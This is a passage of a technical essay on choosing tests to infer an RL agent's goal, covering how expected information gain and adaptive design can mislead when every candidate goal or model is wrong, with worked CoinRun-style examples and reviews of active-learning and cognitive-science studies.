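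Opposite verdicts from two runs, or large swings within one run, are strong signs that neither candidate is the true goal, because they would be rare if either were. Suppose that goal 1 is true and the two goals start with equal probabilities. The odds in favour of goal 2 start at 1, and their expected value stays at 1 however many tests the experimenter runs and however they are chosen. These odds therefore have at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99 to 1. Two runs that each stop when one goal reaches a probability of 0.99 would give opposite verdicts at most about 2% of the time, but in the example with 95% success they do so half the time. If either candidate is true, a single run has at most about a 1 in 9,800 chance of swinging from 0.99 for one goal to 0.99 for the other and back again.

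Fudenberg and colleagues consider the objection that a learner who kept changing their mind would notice and reconsider the model. They reply that every sequence of results has some probability under the learner's model, so a Bayesian need not reject it. They add that their theory can also be read as predicting what happens before a less strictly Bayesian learner tests the model and gives it up. This second reading suits goal inference better. The updating rule will not detect that the true goal is missing from the candidates, so the experimenter has to check separately, by comparing runs or looking back over the history of one run.

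The runs also have to be able to diverge. If the software always breaks the initial tie in favour of D, four runs in the self-confirming example will all agree roughly one time in three, compared with one in eight if it breaks the tie at random. Resampling the results of a single run, as Huggins and Miller propose for fixed datasets, doesn't replace a new run. A run of a hundred type E tests with 95 successes will favour goal 1 in almost every resample, because it contains no results from D. Runs can also disagree for other reasons, for example because the agent remembers earlier tests and behaves differently in later ones.

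Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the list of candidates is adequate, because under uniform dominance most runs end with the same wrong goal. In the running example, where the experimenter uses only test A, about 93% of runs that stop at a posterior of 0.99 end with "right end".

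## Tests on which all candidates agree

The experimenter in the running example never runs test B, which removes the bright texture, because the candidates "coin" and "right end" both give "right" a probability of 0.9 on that test.

The expected information gain (EIG) of a test is zero whenever the candidates agree about it, however many there are. Write m₁, m₂, … for their predictions about a test and m̄ = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … for the pooled prediction. The EIG, as the average KL divergence from the pooled prediction, is then

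EIG = p₁D(m₁ ‖ m̄) + p₂D(m₂ ‖ m̄) + …

If every candidate makes the same prediction m, the pooled prediction is also m, and each term contains D(m ‖ m) = 0. The EIG is therefore zero whatever the agent would do, because the formula does not include the agent's true behaviour. Conversely, a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so a test has zero EIG only if all candidates with nonzero probability agree about it. Disagreement sampling also gives no weight to these tests, because the gap between the predictions is zero.

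The score is correct about the posterior, because Bayes' rule changes nothing when every candidate gives the result the same probability. If the agent went left in a thousand runs of B, "coin" and "right end" would each be exactly as probable as before. An experimenter learns something from B only by comparing the results with the prediction the candidates share.

Near-agreement has almost the same effect. If "right end" gave a probability of 0.88 on test B instead of 0.9, the EIG at equal priors would be 0.0007 bits, against 0.531 for test A. Rainforth and colleagues describe a related problem in linear regression, where the EIG about the coefficients is highest at the extreme values of the input, whatever the prior. The experimenter then never samples the values in between, where measurements would reveal a curve.

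### Five runs of test B

Suppose the experimenter runs B five times anyway, having decided beforehand to reject the shared prediction if the agent goes right at most twice. If the shared prediction were true, the experimenter would reject it with probability 0.009. Since the agent really goes right only 20% of the time, the probability of rejection is 0.94.

The most likely result, one right and four lefts, is about 900 times as probable under the true rate as under the shared prediction. On test A, it would typically take about 44 runs to reach the same ratio against "right end", because that candidate's prediction is only 0.22 bits from the truth there, compared with 1.97 bits on B. Some design criteria score a test higher if it is more likely to expose this kind of misfit, but EIG does not.

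### How candidates come to agree

Candidate goals are usually chosen because they explain the training behaviour, so they all make the same predictions on the training levels. Each candidate also depends on only a few features of a level, here the position of the coin or of the right end. If a test changes only features that neither the candidates nor the competence model depends on, every prediction stays as it was in training, and the EIG is zero by construction. Removing the texture is one such change.

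Candidates written by the same people probably overlap for a similar reason. Someone who has not noticed the texture will leave it out of every goal they write, so ten more candidates from that person may all lead to the same prediction about test B. This is a guess about how people draw up lists, though it seems safe.

Elimination then widens the agreement, since removing a candidate can't create a new disagreement among the rest. Suppose the experimenter had a third candidate, "go for the coin, but only while the bright texture is in view". It predicts "right" with probability 0.1 on test A, like "coin", and 0.2 on test B, which is the system's true probability. With equal priors, the EIG is now 0.479 bits for A and 0.365 for B, so the experimenter starts with A. After seven rights and three lefts, the third candidate has almost no posterior probability, and the EIG of B has fallen to 0.0003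 bits.

The experimenter switches to test B only if lefts outnumber rights at some point, which happens in 43% of experiments. In the other 57%, the results of test A rule out the only candidate that made B worth running.

### Goals that no available test separates

Test B is useful because the shared prediction is false. In other cases where the candidates agree, a test would reveal nothing. In CoinRun the character always starts at the far left, so "reach the right end" and "get as far as possible from the start" should lead to much the same behaviour in every level. If the experimenter can't move the start, the results can't show which goal is right, and the odds between the two stay at their prior values. The EIG is zero in both situations, so the experimenter can't use it to tell them apart.

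In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study how far testing can reduce this ambiguity. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. They prove that two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in every possible environment exactly when multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They regard this remaining ambiguity as harmless, a matter of units.

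A further experiment could remove other ambiguities. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Its only reward may be at x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. When new walls change the distances, the agent prefers y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows that y also gives it a reward.

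Amin and Singh show that a few experiments are enough if the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose within each pair, so each experiment halves the number of contenders for the best state. A similar search finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of experiments grows with log(d/ε) for d states and accuracy ε, so 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01 would take around 20 experiments.

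Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that an experimenter would have this much control. An experimenter limited to certain environments can at best try all of them, and any ambiguity left after that remains. But even a limited choice is much better than a single environment. On a ten-by-ten grid with one square worth 10 and five worth 1, the best method that used one maze still had an average error of more than 5 on the square it estimated least accurately. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) note that the ambiguity also remains when a person actively helps the agent learn the reward but does so in only one environment.

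These guarantees require an agent that acts optimally for some reward over the listed states. If the states include the agent's position but not the texture's, the true goal is outside the set. This failure may not be obvious, because a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. No experiment can exclude it, so the set of rewards consistent with the results never becomes empty. Amin and Singh's rule for choosing environments has the same problem as EIG. It scores an environment by how many of the surviving rewards the result is guaranteed to rule out, and that number is zero if the same behaviour is optimal for all the non-constant ones.

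Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that EIG can waste questions on differences between reward functions that don't affect behaviour in the intended use. They prefer questions whose answers should bring reward functions drawn from the posterior into agreement on what matters, such as how to rank the behaviours the system might show in deployment. In their experiments, their method was up to 85% better than EIG at learning rewards that transfer to new domains. But they assume that some candidate predicts people's answers about as well as the true reward does. Once the surviving candidates agree on what matters, the method assigns no value to further questions, even if all those candidates are wrong.

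### The disagreement region

Machine learning has a theory of learners that deliberately skip cases on which all candidates agree. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) defines the disagreement region of a set of candidates as all the cases on which at least two of them differ. The candidates here give yes/no answers instead of probabilities. The basic algorithm, due to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, goes through randomly drawn cases, asks for the right answer only when a case lies in the disagreement region, and discards every candidate that got it wrong.

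If one candidate is always right, the algorithm never discards it. Any answer that all the remaining candidates share must therefore be correct, so there is no need to ask.

How much the algorithm saves depends on the disagreement coefficient. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) explains that this coefficient governs the number of answers that learners of this type need. For any fraction r, there is a set of candidates that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of cases. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r, of the fraction of cases on which at least two of these candidates disagree, divided by r. For example, the cases might be numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, where each candidate gives the answer "yes" from some threshold upwards. Candidates within r of the best then have thresholds at most r away on either side, so they disagree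 on a stretch of length 2r and the coefficient is 2. If the coefficient is small and one candidate is right on every case, the error falls exponentially with the number of answers.

The disagreement coefficient can also be large. If each candidate assigns "yes" to the cases inside an interval, and the true interval is 0.01 long, the coefficient is 100. Short intervals anywhere else are almost as accurate as the true one, so the remaining candidates disagree on nearly every case for a long time.

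When no candidate is perfect, it is no longer safe to skip cases on which all the remaining candidates agree. Suppose cases are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each candidate is a threshold that gives "yes" for every case at or above it. The right answer is "yes" from 0.3 upwards, except between 0.6 and 0.7, where it is "no". The best threshold is 0.3, which is wrong on 10% of cases. If the algorithm tests a case between 0.3 and 0.6 before any case from the exception, the "yes" eliminates every threshold above that case. The remaining thresholds all give "yes" for the exception, so the algorithm never tests it and settles at 0.3. A quarter of the time, a case from the exception comes first, and the "no" eliminates every threshold at or below it. The algorithm then settles at 0.7, which is wrong on 30% of cases, and never tests the cases between 0.3 and 0.6 that would reveal the mistake.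 Either way, the remaining thresholds fit every answer the algorithm received.

Researchers have since developed algorithms for the agnostic setting, which *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) defines as one where the truth is not among the candidates. The versions that Hanneke describes discard a candidate only when they have strong statistical evidence that another is better, so they are very unlikely to lose the best one. They still ask only about cases in or near the disagreement region, which is enough to rank the candidates because two candidates make the same errors wherever they agree. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that every class of candidates can benefit from active learning in this setting. However, all these guarantees compare the learner with the best candidate on the list. An algorithm that asks only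 about disputed cases can find that candidate without discovering how often it is wrong on cases where all the candidates agree.

### Adding "none of these"

An obvious remedy is to add a candidate that stands for all the goals nobody has thought of. Barnard argued, in remarks published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Probabilities have to add up to one over all the possibilities, so the probabilities of the listed hypotheses must add up to less than one.

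But EIG and Bayes' rule can use this candidate only if it makes predictions. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines the judgments of several approaches to consciousness, discusses adding an "Unknown Theory X" but raises the problem of what probability to give it and what it would predict.

The simplest choice is to assign "none of these" a prediction of 0.5 in every yes/no test. Suppose "none of these" starts with a probability of 0.1, and "coin" and "right end" with 0.45 each. Test B then has an EIG of 0.062 bits. After ten typical runs of test A, the posterior for "right end" is 0.69 instead of 0.9998, with nearly all the rest on "none of these". This removes most of the false certainty.

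Adding "none of these" doesn't get the experimenter to run test B, though. Each candidate is equally sure of its prediction on A and on B, but the pooled prediction is always closer to 0.5 on A, so A has the higher EIG at every posterior. With typical results on A, "none of these" takes about 85 runs to reach 0.99. It does so only because its prediction of 0.5 has a smaller KL divergence from the true 0.7 than the 0.9 of "right end" does (0.119 bits against 0.222). A prediction of 0.4 would be just as reasonable for an unknown goal, but its divergence would be 0.265 bits, and a long series of runs of A would then favour "right end".

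A better version treats the success rate as unknown. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) compares a law that predicts success every time with an alternative under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The alternative gives each possible number of successes in n trials the same probability, 1/(n + 1). If each hypothesis starts with probability 1/2, n successes without a failure raise the law's probability to (n + 1)/(n + 2).

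Suppose "none of these" has a separate unknown rate for each test. Results on A then change its prediction for A but leave its prediction for B at 0.5. After two rights in a row on A, the expected information gain (EIG) about which candidate is correct is 0.053 bits for B and 0.036 bits for A, so the experimenter switches to B. One right and four lefts on B would raise the probability of "none of these" from 0.08 to 0.97.

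The remedy can work, but how well it works depends on several arbitrary choices. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same results would raise the probability of "none of these" only to 0.75. The remedy also gives the same EIG to every untried test for which the other candidates share a prediction of 0.9, so changing the colour of the sky looks as promising as removing the texture. And if the other candidates all predict 0.5, the EIG is still zero, because "none of these" also starts at 0.5. Two runs of such a test could be informative together, but a rule that looks only one test ahead won't choose the first.

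With enough data, this version also rejects any candidate that is even slightly wrong. If "right end" predicts 0.9 and the true rate is 0.88, the probability of "none of these" will reach 0.99 after about 5,000 runs. That conclusion is correct, but an experimenter might reasonably have kept "right end" as a good approximation.

A high probability for "none of these" also doesn't identify the goal, so someone has to propose a new candidate. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, take the new hypothesis's probability from the catch-all and leave the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this procedure lacks the usual guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis once someone has proposed it, because people could keep adding false hypotheses tailored to the results so far. The paper's repair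 is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old data. An experimenter who thinks of "bright texture" only after seeing the results of test B would therefore have to run new tests before raising its probability.

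## When adaptive tests do worse than random ones

An experimenter who chooses tests by expected information gain (EIG) can skip tests on which all the candidates agree, and also tests on which they disagree, if some other test always scores higher. When every candidate is wrong, skipping these tests can leave the experimenter with worse predictions than random testing would.

### A line fitted at its two ends

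Suppose an experimenter can set an input x anywhere between 0 and 1 and measure an output y, with some random noise. The candidates are all possible straight lines. Sloman and colleagues show that EIG is highest at the input where the experimenter is least sure of the line's height. That input is at one of the extremes, as in the linear regression that Rainforth and colleagues describe, so every test goes to x = 0 or x = 1, and in the long run half go to each.

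A test in the middle would still be informative, but less so than another test at an end. After five tests at each end, with no prior knowledge of the line, the EIG is 0.07 bits for a test at x = 0.5 and 0.13 bits for one at an end. The results don't affect the choice, because uncertainty about a line depends on where the tests were, not on their results. So the experimenter could write out the whole sequence of tests in advance, and it would be the same whether or not the truth is a line.

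Now let the truth be y = x² plus noise. At the tested inputs x² equals 0 and 1, so the fitted line approaches y = x, which matches the true average at both. Between them it is too high, by 0.25 at x = 0.5. Its mean squared error over the range is

∫₀¹ (x − x²)² dx = 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 = 1/30

The best line over the range is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180. Random tests spread evenly over the range would lead to that line. The adaptive experimenter ends up with six times the error, and more tests don't help. The experimenter also can't detect the problem from the results, because their line fits every tested input as well as the true curve does.

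This extra prediction error over the target distribution comes from choosing the data adaptively. Sloman and colleagues call it active learning bias, a name they take from a 2021 paper by Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth.

### A bias that more data does not remove

*Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (Sugiyama, 2005) traces the problem to covariate shift, where the training inputs have a different distribution from the inputs the model must make predictions for. The squared error has a part due to noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of tests n grows, and a part due to the wrong model, which need not shrink at all. The standard method picks tests to minimise only the noise part. Sugiyama shows that this is justified if the model's error is small compared with 1/√n, so an error of a given size matters more in a larger experiment.

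In the straight-line example, after n tests, noise with standard deviation σ adds about (4/3)σ²/n to the error if the tests are at the ends and about 2σ²/n if they are random. With σ = 1, testing at the ends gives better predictions for roughly the first 30 tests. With σ = 0.1, random tests give better predictions after only a few.

Sugiyama's own simulation fitted a quadratic to 100 noisy measurements of the curve 1 − x + x² + δx³. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

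| δ | Inputs chosen by the standard method | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (model correct) | 1.34 | 2.60 |
| 0.04 | 3.27 | 2.62 |
| 0.5 | 303 | 6.87 |

The curve for δ = 0.04 looks almost the same as the curve for δ = 0, but the small difference is enough to remove the advantage. The effects were much milder on eight practical data sets. On five of them, the standard method was no better than random choice, but its error was at most about a quarter higher. On the other three, its error was 7 to 12% lower.

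A year later, Bach's *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* extended the analysis to a family of models that includes logistic regression, which handles yes-or-no outcomes. When the model is wrong and the tests don't follow the target distribution, the estimate generally stays biased however many results come in, unless the experimenter reweights them. In Bach's simulations, three common adaptive rules did worse than random sampling and converged to the wrong estimate. One picks the test that should most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is close to what EIG does. Bach asks why anyone would use a strategy that beats random choice only under assumptions they usually can't check.

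### A thousand simulated experiments

Sloman and colleagues asked whether the same thing happens with EIG. They simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 tests each, in which the truth was a quadratic curve with random coefficients and the input ranged from 0 to 100. They fitted a line, a quadratic and a cubic to the results of tests chosen either by EIG or at random, and scored each fitted model by the probability it gave to 100 new observations from across the range.

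With the quadratic and cubic models, which can both represent the truth, EIG reduced the error faster than random tests did, and both methods ended with the same error. With the linear model, EIG gave worse predictions than random tests.

Sloman and colleagues then compared the bias with the degree of misspecification, which they define as the KL divergence of the best-fitting model from the truth, averaged over the target distribution. In a shorter version of the paper, they report a correlation of 0.95 between the two for the linear model. The results can't affect the choice of tests here, so the correlation can't arise in the way they had expected, with a worse model leading the experimenter to worse tests. Instead, the same tests produce more bias when the truth is further from a line. If the truth in the earlier example were 2x² instead of x², the tests would still be at the ends, but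 the extra error would be four times as large.

### What assuming more noise does

The bias disappeared when Sloman and colleagues fitted the same wrong models with an assumed noise standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the true 100. Assuming more noise changes which tests have the highest EIG and spreads out the model's predictions. To separate the two effects, they repeated the simulation with the noisier model but used the tests that EIG had selected for the original model. The bias fell by nearly the same amount, so almost all of the improvement came from the wider predictions.

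They suggest that a noisier model is less misspecified, and report that the largest KL divergence fell from 4.44 to 1.85, using natural logarithms. This explanation seems doubtful, because a model with ten times too much noise has a divergence of 1.81 even if its curve is exactly right. By this measure, the extra noise made the model worse in every experiment where the divergence started below about 1.83, which is probably most of them, since 4.44 was the largest value.

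A simpler explanation is that the score becomes less sensitive to errors. The penalty for a squared error is inversely proportional to the assumed variance, so assuming a noise standard deviation ten times larger makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. In the straight-line example, the fitted line approaches y = x whatever noise the experimenter assumes, and its mean squared error stays at 1/30.

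An experimenter who assumes more noise can even fail to detect a wrong goal. Suppose the experimenter in the running example trusts the agent's competence less and moves every prediction halfway towards 0.5. Test A still has the highest EIG at every posterior, and "right end" still wins, though it gains only 0.49 bits a run instead of 1.27. But "right end" now gives "right" a probability of 0.7 on test A, which is exactly the true rate, so no number of runs of A would show that the goal is wrong. Runs of B could, because "right end" still gives a probability of 0.7 there to something that happens 20% of the time.

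Sloman and colleagues also tried a yes/no version, in which they fitted a linear logistic model to outcomes from a quadratic one. Adaptive tests did worse than random ones at all three noise levels. The bias shrank when they assumed more noise, but it never disappeared. They picked the true curves to make the misspecification as large as possible, so we can't infer much about typical cases from the size of the effect.

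### Choices between gambles

Their most realistic simulation concerns people's attitudes to risk. A simulated participant accepts or declines a gamble that wins an amount G with probability p and otherwise loses an amount L. The experimenter has 200 random gambles to choose from and wants to predict the participant's choices on all of them.

The experimenter's model is a simple version of expected utility theory, in which the gamble's value is

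V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α

and the participant accepts with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−V)). The only unknown is α, which sets how strongly the value of money depends on the amount. When the participants really followed this model, EIG and random choice both led to nearly the best possible predictions, and EIG got there faster.

In the misspecified case, the participants followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. It distorts the probabilities and multiplies the value of losses, here by a factor between 1 and 2. Sloman and colleagues used only participants whose choices no value of α could match. Choosing gambles by EIG then led to systematically worse predictions than choosing them at random. The bias again tended to grow with the misspecification, though less regularly than for the curves. Assuming noisier choices again reduced it.

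The experimenter can miss what a fair bet to win or lose $10 would show. The bet's value is zero for every α, so every version of the model predicts that the participant will accept half the time, and the EIG is zero. But a participant who counts losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, with α = 0.5 and undistorted probabilities, would accept only 31% of the time. An experimenter choosing at random would sometimes offer a bet like this, but one maximizing EIG would not while any other bet could separate the values of α.

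### Three parts of the error

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide the prediction error into three parts. Let f be the true average outcome, b the prediction of the best model in the set, and m the prediction of the fitted model. Writing m − f as (b − f) + (m − b) and squaring gives

E[(m − f)²] = E[(b − f)²] + E[(m − b)²] + 2E[(b − f)(m − b)]

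where E is an average over the target distribution. The term E[(b − f)²] is the error due to misspecification, which no choice of tests can change. E[(m − b)²] is the estimation error, from ending up with a model other than the best one. The last term is an interaction between the two. It adds to the error if the fitted model tends to differ from the best one in the same direction as the best one differs from the truth, and it offsets some of the error if the directions tend to be opposite.

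For the line fitted at its ends, the three parts are 1/180, 1/36 and 0. The interaction is zero because the fitted line is 1/6 above the best line at every input and the best line's own errors average to zero. Earlier analyses of linear regression had no interaction term for this reason. Tang and colleagues show that the interaction can matter for other models, and they use it to design new rules for choosing tests.

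In the running example, suppose the conclusion about the agent has to hold over a mix of 80% situations like test C, 10% like A and 10% like B. Random tests in those proportions would favour "coin", whose mean squared error over the mix is 0.093. The EIG experimenter runs only A and ends up with "right end", whose error is 0.181. That error is the sum of the 0.093 for "coin", an estimation error of 0.264 and an interaction of −0.176, which cancels two-thirds of the estimation error. The interaction is negative because the two candidates tend to err in opposite directions, as they do on test A. It can never cancel more than the whole estimation error, because the chosen candidate would then have a lower error than the best one.

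Tang and colleagues also compared EIG with random tests in simulations where they fitted a line to the results of only ten tests. The two methods had similar errors when the true function was a line. When it was a quadratic or a cubic, EIG had the larger error on average, but its results varied a lot from run to run.

### Predicting behaviour and naming a goal

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, and all of it concerns prediction. Sloman and colleagues note that experimenters often care more about the parameters themselves, such as a person's taste for risk, and that biased estimates could lead to poor treatment recommendations. But they measured only prediction error, which can be a poor guide to whether an interpretation is right. For example, the lines y = x and y = x − 1/6 have the same slope, so the tests at the ends would give an experimenter the right average rate of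 increase in y, despite six times the prediction error.

The inferred goal can also be wrong without any active learning bias. If the target distribution contains tests A, B and C in equal shares, "right end" has a mean squared error of 0.230 and "coin" has 0.287. The EIG experimenter then settles on "right end", the better of the two candidates, and random tests would do no better, but the agent is actually heading for the texture. When C dominates the mix, random tests improve the predictions by replacing "right end" with "coin", which is also wrong.

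Random testing can still help find the right goal, because it sometimes includes tests that EIG would never select. A hundred random tests from that mix would include about ten runs of B. Five of those runs would probably be enough to show that both candidates are wrong, if the experimenter compares the results with the prediction the candidates share.

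## Adaptive experiments on rival theories of human cognition

Cognitive scientists have used adaptive tests for years to choose between theories that few of them would call exactly true. A participant can complete only so many trials, and rival theories often predict almost the same responses, so the choice of trials matters. In *Adaptive Design Optimization*, Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues argue that deciding between models begins with designing the most informative experiment possible. Their method (ADO) picks the stimulus whose response has the highest mutual information with the identity of the true model. This mutual information is the same quantity as the expected information gain (EIG) about the model.

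What is new is that each theory has free parameters, such as how fast a person forgets. A model m with parameters θ therefore has no single prediction for a test d. ADO uses an average over the parameter values, weighted by how probable they currently are:

p(y | m, d) = ∫ p(y | θ, m, d) p(θ | m) dθ

ADO then computes the EIG as before, using these averages as the models' predictions. In goal inference, the agent's unknown competence corresponds to θ.

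### Forgetting curves

People forget quickly just after learning something and more slowly later. Three simple curves describe this about equally well. The probability of recall at time t after learning is a(t + 1)^(−b) in the power model, ae^(−bt) in the exponential model, and a/(1 + bt) in the hyperbolic model. In *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung used ADO to choose among these models. They describe this as the first use of ADO with human participants.

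Each participant saw six words, rehearsed them for five seconds, read distractor words aloud for a set time and then typed the words they remembered. ADO chose three delays between 1 and 40 seconds for each participant, who did nine trials at each, giving 54 remembered-or-forgotten results per delay. After each participant the experimenters updated the models and chose new delays for the next. Five participants made up one experiment, and the experimenters ran four such experiments independently, with 20 people in all. These were the final probabilities:

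| Experiment | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Cavagnaro and colleagues interpreted experiments 2 and 4 as clear support for the power model and the other two as inconclusive. Multiplying the odds from all four would give the power model a probability above 0.99, but nearly all of that support comes from experiment 4. Without it, the power model would have a probability of about 0.36, behind the hyperbolic model at 0.48.

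The verdicts also changed a lot from one participant to the next. All the experiments began with delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds. The first participant's data raised the probability of the power model from 1/3 to 0.58 in experiment 2 and to 0.54 in experiment 3. The second participant's data then raised it to 0.91 in experiment 2 but lowered it to 0.10 in experiment 3.

Cavagnaro and colleagues suspect that the participants differed. Some people may forget exponentially or hyperbolically while most follow the power model. Or performance may vary more than the models allow, so that an extreme result can count as evidence for the wrong model. The second explanation looks plausible, because their updating rule treats the five participants as if they all had the same a and b. If those values differ between people, no model in the set would describe all five together, even if each person followed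 a power curve.

They also warn that ADO finds the best tests only for separating the listed models, so they recommend it for confirming theories rather than exploring. They were less worried about the parameter priors, which they expected the data to outweigh quickly unless the priors were pathological. In a later study of the power and exponential models, *Model discrimination through adaptive experimentation*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung (2011) compared ADO with two non-adaptive designs and again reported success with it.

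### The prior's two roles

Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, show that the priors deserve more worry, because ADO uses them both for inference and for choosing stimuli. A vague prior seems modest for inference, since the data will correct it. When ADO chooses stimuli, however, the prior serves as a forecast of how participants will respond. A uniform prior then assumes that every parameter value is equally common among the participants, which is usually false.

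A false forecast makes the EIG wrong. One of their examples is a test of ability with a 20% chance of guessing the right answer. The question ADO selects will change the posterior more than expected if the participants are much weaker than the prior assumes, and less than expected if they are much stronger. But in their simulations the posterior approached the true ability equally fast in both groups. The weaker participants' answers were surprising mostly because they were guesses, so a large change in the posterior does not necessarily mean progress towards the truth.

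Even so, ADO did well at estimating parameters. In the ability test, each simulated participant answered 31 questions. A fixed design used each of 31 difficulty levels once, while ADO could repeat some and skip others. ADO with a wrong prior ended up with better estimates than the fixed design with the right prior.

A second simulation estimated a and b for people who all followed the power model. ADO beat the fixed design under each kind of prior, though it could choose from 101 delays and the fixed design had only ten. Here the prior mattered more than the design, since the fixed design with the right prior generally did better than ADO with a misleading prior.

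Estimation is fairly safe because one of the parameter values is true and each value makes the same predictions throughout the experiment. No choice of tests can therefore favour a wrong value in the long run.

### When the true model starts behind

A model with free parameters doesn't have this protection at the start. Its prediction is an average over parameter values, and that average can be far from what a particular person does even if the model is true of that person. As results come in, the parameter values that fit them get more weight, and the prediction shifts. The true model can therefore predict worse than its rivals in the early trials and recover later.

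The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose an agent wants the coin, which lies on a ledge beyond a difficult jump. The experimenter thinks the agent has a 95% chance of being skilled and a 5% chance of being clumsy, whichever goal it has. The table gives the probability that it reaches the ledge.

| Goal | If skilled | If clumsy | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.875 |
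| Right end | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.29 |

In fact the agent is clumsy and reaches the ledge only 40% of the time. After ten runs with four successes, the posterior for "right end" is 0.94, starting from equal priors. By then the success probability predicted by "coin" has fallen from 0.875 to 0.41, close to the true value of 0.40. But the posterior for "coin" is now so low that it would take about 130 runs of this test to equal that of "right end".

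A second test could prevent the error by placing the coin and the right end together beyond the same jump. The agent would then get there with probability 0.9 if skilled and 0.4 if clumsy, whichever of the two is its goal. This test's EIG about the goal is zero before the first run, but four successes in ten runs would show that the agent is clumsy. Ten typical runs of the ledge test after that would give "coin" a probability of 0.95.

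This test becomes informative about the goal if the agent misses the ledge twice in a row. "Coin" is then plausible mainly if the agent is clumsy, while "right end" is still plausible if the agent is skilled. The EIG is now 0.017 bits for the second test and 0.013 for the ledge test, so an adaptive experimenter switches to the second test and can recover. Sloman and colleagues show that experimenters can't rely on this recovery.

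They simulated people who forget according to either the power or the exponential model, then used ADO or fixed delays to identify the model. Each experiment had 100 trials, and the true model was always in the set with a prior of 0.5. There were two priors for the parameters, A and B, each with a matching population. Prior A makes all values of a and b between 0 and 1 equally likely. Prior B makes the models' predictions as varied as possible, which requires much slower forgetting, especially in the exponential model.

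With the right prior, the posterior moved steadily towards the true model, and faster with ADO than with fixed delays. With the wrong prior, it moved towards the wrong model at first, and ADO made this worse. When participants came from population A and the experimenter used prior B, the results could be misleading for at least 80 trials. The reverse mismatch took less time to correct.

This is less surprising given the size of the mismatch. Half of the exponential forgetters in population A have b above 0.5, so they keep less than 1% of their initial recall after ten seconds. Under prior B, a b above 0.5 has a probability of 1/16 in the power model and about 1 in 10²⁴ in the exponential model. Very fast forgetting therefore counts at first as strong evidence for the power model, even in someone who forgets exponentially. This probably explains much of the error, though Sloman and colleagues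 pool the results for both kinds of forgetter.

They compare the problem to a choice between exploring and exploiting. ADO focuses on stimuli where the models currently seem to differ most, so it can skip stimuli that would correct the parameter estimates behind those predictions. With enough trials, ADO still identifies the true model, because that model is in the set and its true parameter values have some prior probability. If the true model is missing, as in the gamble simulation, more trials can't correct the error.

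The result also qualifies the earlier rule that opposite verdicts are a sign of a missing goal. When the agent's competence is unknown, a false goal's chance of reaching 0.99 is at most 1 in 99 on average over agents drawn from the experimenter's prior, but it can be higher for an agent that is unlikely under that prior. Opposite verdicts may then be due to a wrong competence prior rather than a missing goal.

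### Precautions

Sloman and colleagues suggest using some trials to estimate the models' parameters before comparing the models. In an earlier study of how people weigh present against future rewards, Cavagnaro and others did this for three-quarters of each 80-trial experiment. Another option is to use each participant's data to improve the prior for the next participant, although this may be unfair in settings such as educational testing.

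A third is to simulate the whole experiment beforehand with several kinds of participant, including kinds that don't match the prior, and check that it finds the true model each time. This seems the easiest to apply to tests of goals, since it doesn't require running the real agent. However, it only reveals problems with the kinds of agent that someone has thought to simulate.

Changing the score helped less than they had hoped. Maximising information about the model and its parameters together reduced the problem in one of the mismatched cases but seemed to make it worse in the other. They also propose an exploration bonus that shrinks over time, which they did not test. Uniform priors are a good choice for estimating parameters, but the researchers find no equally simple advice for choosing between models.

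### Choosing experiments without the theories

With all of these precautions, researchers still use the theories to choose which tests to run. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman question this practice in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*. They simulated communities of scientists who choose experiments, build explanations of the results and learn from one another.

*Against theory-motivated data collection in science*, a conference abstract of the work, compares simulated scientists who chose experiments in different ways. Some tried to confirm their theories, some tried to falsify them, some looked for experiments on which theories disagreed, some looked for novelty, and some chose at random. Those who chose at random developed the most accurate accounts of the simulated world. The rest developed accounts that looked promising on the data they had collected but badly misrepresented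 the world as a whole.

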